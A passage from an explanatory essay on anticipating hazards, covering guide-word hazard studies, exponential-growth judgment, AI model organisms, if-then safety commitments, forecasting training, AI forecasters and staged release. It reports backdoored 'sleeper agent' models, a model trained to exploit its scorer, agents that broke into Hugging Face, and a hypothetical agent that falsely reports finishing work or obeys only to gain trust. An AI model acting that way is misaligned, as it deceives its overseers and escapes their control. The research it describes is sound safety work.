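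Splitting "other causes" into named parts also brings more hazards to mind, as support theory predicts, but people still have to think of the parts. Engineers make this easier with fixed prompts. In a hazard and operability study, a method that chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team writes down what should happen at each step of a process. It then applies a list of guide words to find ways the step could go wrong. Here is how a team might apply some of them to an AI agent that is supposed to delete customer records more than seven years old:

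| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The agent deletes nothing but reports that it has finished |
| More | It also deletes records that are six years old |
| As well as | It deletes the old records and the backups |
| Reverse | It keeps the old records and deletes the new ones |
| Other than | It moves the records to another company's server |

Nobody needs to have seen any of these failures before. The words "as well as" might have led the designers of Castle Bravo to ask what lithium-7 could do besides absorb a neutron, though they would still have needed measurements to find the answer.

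The method starts from what a system is supposed to do, so it helps less with behaviour that has little to do with any planned step. The agents that broke into Hugging Face began by leaving each other messages. This counts as something done "as well as" their task, but so does almost anything else, and a team would still have had to imagine it. Engineers also can't easily check how complete such a study is, because they have no full list of hazards to compare it with.

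### Making growth easier to judge

People judge exponential growth better when they know its doubling time, but asking them when it will reach a given level can help even more. In the experiment by Schonger and Sele, two further groups of students estimated when an epidemic would reach 1 million cases instead of how many cases there would be in 30 days. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that their median answer was the correct 30 days, whether they heard a growth rate or a doubling time. Among students who heard the doubling time, 21% of those asked about the time overestimated it, while 67% of those asked about the number of cases underestimated it.

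Students also judged the benefit of slowing the epidemic much better when they estimated it as a delay rather than as a number of cases prevented. The measures in the scenario would have delayed the millionth case by about 50 days, and 36% to 44% of the students underestimated the delay. When other students estimated how many cases the same measures would prevent, 87% to 94% answered too low.

Part of the advantage of asking for a date instead of a quantity is arithmetical. If cases double every three days, someone who misses one doubling gets the date wrong by only three days but gets half the correct number of cases. But this doesn't explain why fewer students erred in the dangerous direction. A minister who wants to know how fast AI is improving may do better to ask when AI agents will be able to do a month's work than how much work they will be able to do in 2028.

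Lammers and colleagues had found that working through an epidemic one doubling at a time raised people's estimates. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, tested this again with 124 German students. All of them read that cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days and estimated the total 15 days later. If the trend continued, it would be 50,000 × 2⁵, or 1.6 million. Students who were told to double the number every three days, and had space to write down each step, gave estimates 142% higher on average than the rest. But they were significantly more favourable to only one of four measures, limits on social contact, and not to closing restaurants, requiring masks or moving some teaching online. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10% to 15% of the participants in the original study answered carelessly, which would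 have inflated its estimates.

These aids seem to improve arithmetic more reliably than they change people's minds about what to do. Logarithmic charts help too, though some people misread them. None of these methods can show whether a trend will continue, so they work best for a hazard that people are already measuring and that will become serious before its growth slows.

### Building a model with a known fault

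Researchers can train a small model to have a fault they fear in larger ones and then study it, instead of guessing how an unfamiliar mind would behave. They call the small model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Some training meant to remove bad behaviour instead taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Without the experiment, a developer might have assumed that safety training would remove such behaviour. But the researchers created it on purpose, so the results don't show that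 it would arise by accident.

Model organisms can also test whether investigators would notice a problem. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but one failed, which could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its training data or inner workings. Airports similarly test their staff by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

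Building a model organism works only for a fault that somebody already suspects. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it, so nobody could have planned a model organism for it a year earlier. A small model may also be too weak to show the fault. For example, the misaligned answers were nearly absent in OpenAI's weaker models.

### Deciding in advance when to act

Someone who has already decided to leave whenever she sees smoke doesn't need to see how other people in the room react. Psychologists have tested simple plans of this kind, such as "if it is seven o'clock, I will go for a run". Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found that such plans made people considerably more likely to reach their goals. AI developers who plan to stop at a warning sign may find it harder to follow through than a runner does, because their competitors could gain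 when they stop.

AI companies have made similar plans, often called if-then commitments. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models gained dangerous abilities, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. At that point the policy worked as intended, because the company acted before it had proof and before anyone was hurt.

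In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained its promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Competition is one of the main pressures on a company to break such a promise. A company that sets its own threshold can also remove it, so a threshold is more likely to hold if a regulator or a contract enforces it.

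Thresholds have other weaknesses. They cover only dangers that somebody has identified, and they depend on measurements that may stop working as AI improves, as METR's did above 16 hours. Even a clear signal may produce no response if nobody knows whose job it is to act. To prevent this, Davies and Roy-Stang recommend naming in advance who will respond to each kind of AI failure and having an emergency plan ready.

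### Training people to judge better

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues tested whether training improves forecasts, using forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. They gave some randomly chosen volunteers a tutorial of about an hour, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. Over the following year, the trained volunteers' forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers.

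Accuracy here means the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability someone gives and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 55% chance to events that all happen scores 0.45², or about 0.20. To improve that score by 10%, she would have to raise her forecasts to about 57%. That is a good improvement for an hour's work, but it is small compared with the errors that forecasters have made about AI.

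According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting tournaments, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. But that skill came partly from selection and practice, and it didn't stop them from underestimating AI.

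Training can also reduce particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases, including the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game, which gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes, reduced each set of biases by at least about 32% immediately and at least about 24% two or more months later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times.

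Those results come from test questions, and people who do well on a test might still forget the lesson at work. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in 2019 with 290 business students, who played the game either before or after working on a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The case was part of their ordinary coursework, and nobody connected it with the game. Students who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that the most obvious evidence seemed to support. The result is encouraging, but a written case has a known answer and nobody's job depends on it.

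Other remedies have less support. One is to have people think of reasons their first judgment might be wrong. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that this can reduce overconfidence, but that there is little evidence it improves doctors' reasoning.

Davies and Roy-Stang suggest many remedies for people who develop or regulate AI:

- AI developers should write a long list of possible harms before choosing which to work on.
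- Forecasters should record their reasoning, so that hindsight can't change their memory of it.
- Safety researchers should judge a proposal before seeing how popular it is.
- Officials should present options to each decision-maker in a different order, because people give extra weight to the first and last.

Some of these remedies have worked elsewhere, but Davies and Roy-Stang cite no trial of them in AI companies or agencies, and they call for such trials. They couldn't find a remedy for framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether a description mentions lives saved or lives lost. They also cite a financial experiment in which warning people about following the crowd didn't stop them from doing so.

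Davies and Roy-Stang propose an experiment on the illusion of control, a bias that matters particularly for AI. Volunteers would play a game with AI partners that obey 100%, 90% or 80% of their instructions, and then rate how much control they had. If people rated their control far above the true figure, developers might be making the same mistake. Davies and Roy-Stang note that the experiment couldn't represent an AI that obeys for now in order to gain trust.

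### AI systems as forecasters

AI may now be about as good at forecasting as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The tournament included questions on oil prices and the spread of a virus. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

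The win doesn't prove that AI is better than the best human forecasters, who may not have entered, and the questions covered only about four months. But there is other evidence of parity. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between AI and skilled human forecasters on its own questions, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company.

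AI forecasts are also much cheaper and faster. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week's work, while one company's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A regulator could ask an AI the same hundred questions every morning and have staff investigate whenever an answer changed sharply.

But AI forecasters have been least reliable about AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One possible reason is that good forecasters usually start from the past and adjust a little, which works badly when progress speeds up. Some experts instead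 think these failures amount to one mistake, which may not continue. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said the forecaster then just raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

Governments also need to know what would happen if they acted, for example whether licensing AI companies would reduce break-ins by AI agents. When the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now studying this with a strategy game because, unlike in a real economy, they can return to a saved point, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

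An AI forecaster may also share the faults of the system it assesses, especially if both use the same language model. The hospital whose two products misread the same description of chest pain had this problem. And if a model were misaligned, a good record of forecasting oil prices would not guarantee that it would honestly forecast what its successor might do.

### Preparing without a forecast

Some precautions, such as spare capacity, are useful whichever hazard arrives. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* mentions advice that engineers multiply the concrete they think a dam needs by three or even eight, and that managers add extra time to their plans, but reports finding no published test of how well either idea protects against overconfidence. Even so, a hospital with enough nurses to sort referral letters by hand can switch off its AI for any reason, including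 one that nobody predicted. Spare capacity fails if the harm is far larger than the margin, and a manager who needs to save money will be tempted to cut nurses who seem to have nothing to do.

A company can also release a system in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 over about nine months, starting with the smallest version, and watched for misuse before publishing the largest. How much a company learns this way depends on how many people use each version. If a fault causes serious harm in one use out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 uses is

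1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%.

A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 uses has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 uses. Small trials can therefore miss rare faults, and even large ones can miss harm that takes years to appear. Staged release doesn't help if an AI behaves well until it has wide access. A company also can't take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

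People can also choose options they can reverse. They still need to estimate the risk, but a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose it costs a hospital $200,000 a year to keep its nurses trained to work without the AI, and being unable to switch off a faulty system would cost it $5 million. Training is worth the money if the chance of needing to switch off the AI that year is above 4%, so a manager who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% can agree to fund it.

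But decisions can become harder to reverse without anyone noticing. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new and people can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, they depend on it too heavily to change it easily. Even with a short contract, the hospital could be unable to leave the AI company because its nurses had forgotten how to sort the letters. To keep that skill, they would have to sort letters by hand from time to time, even when the AI was working perfectly.
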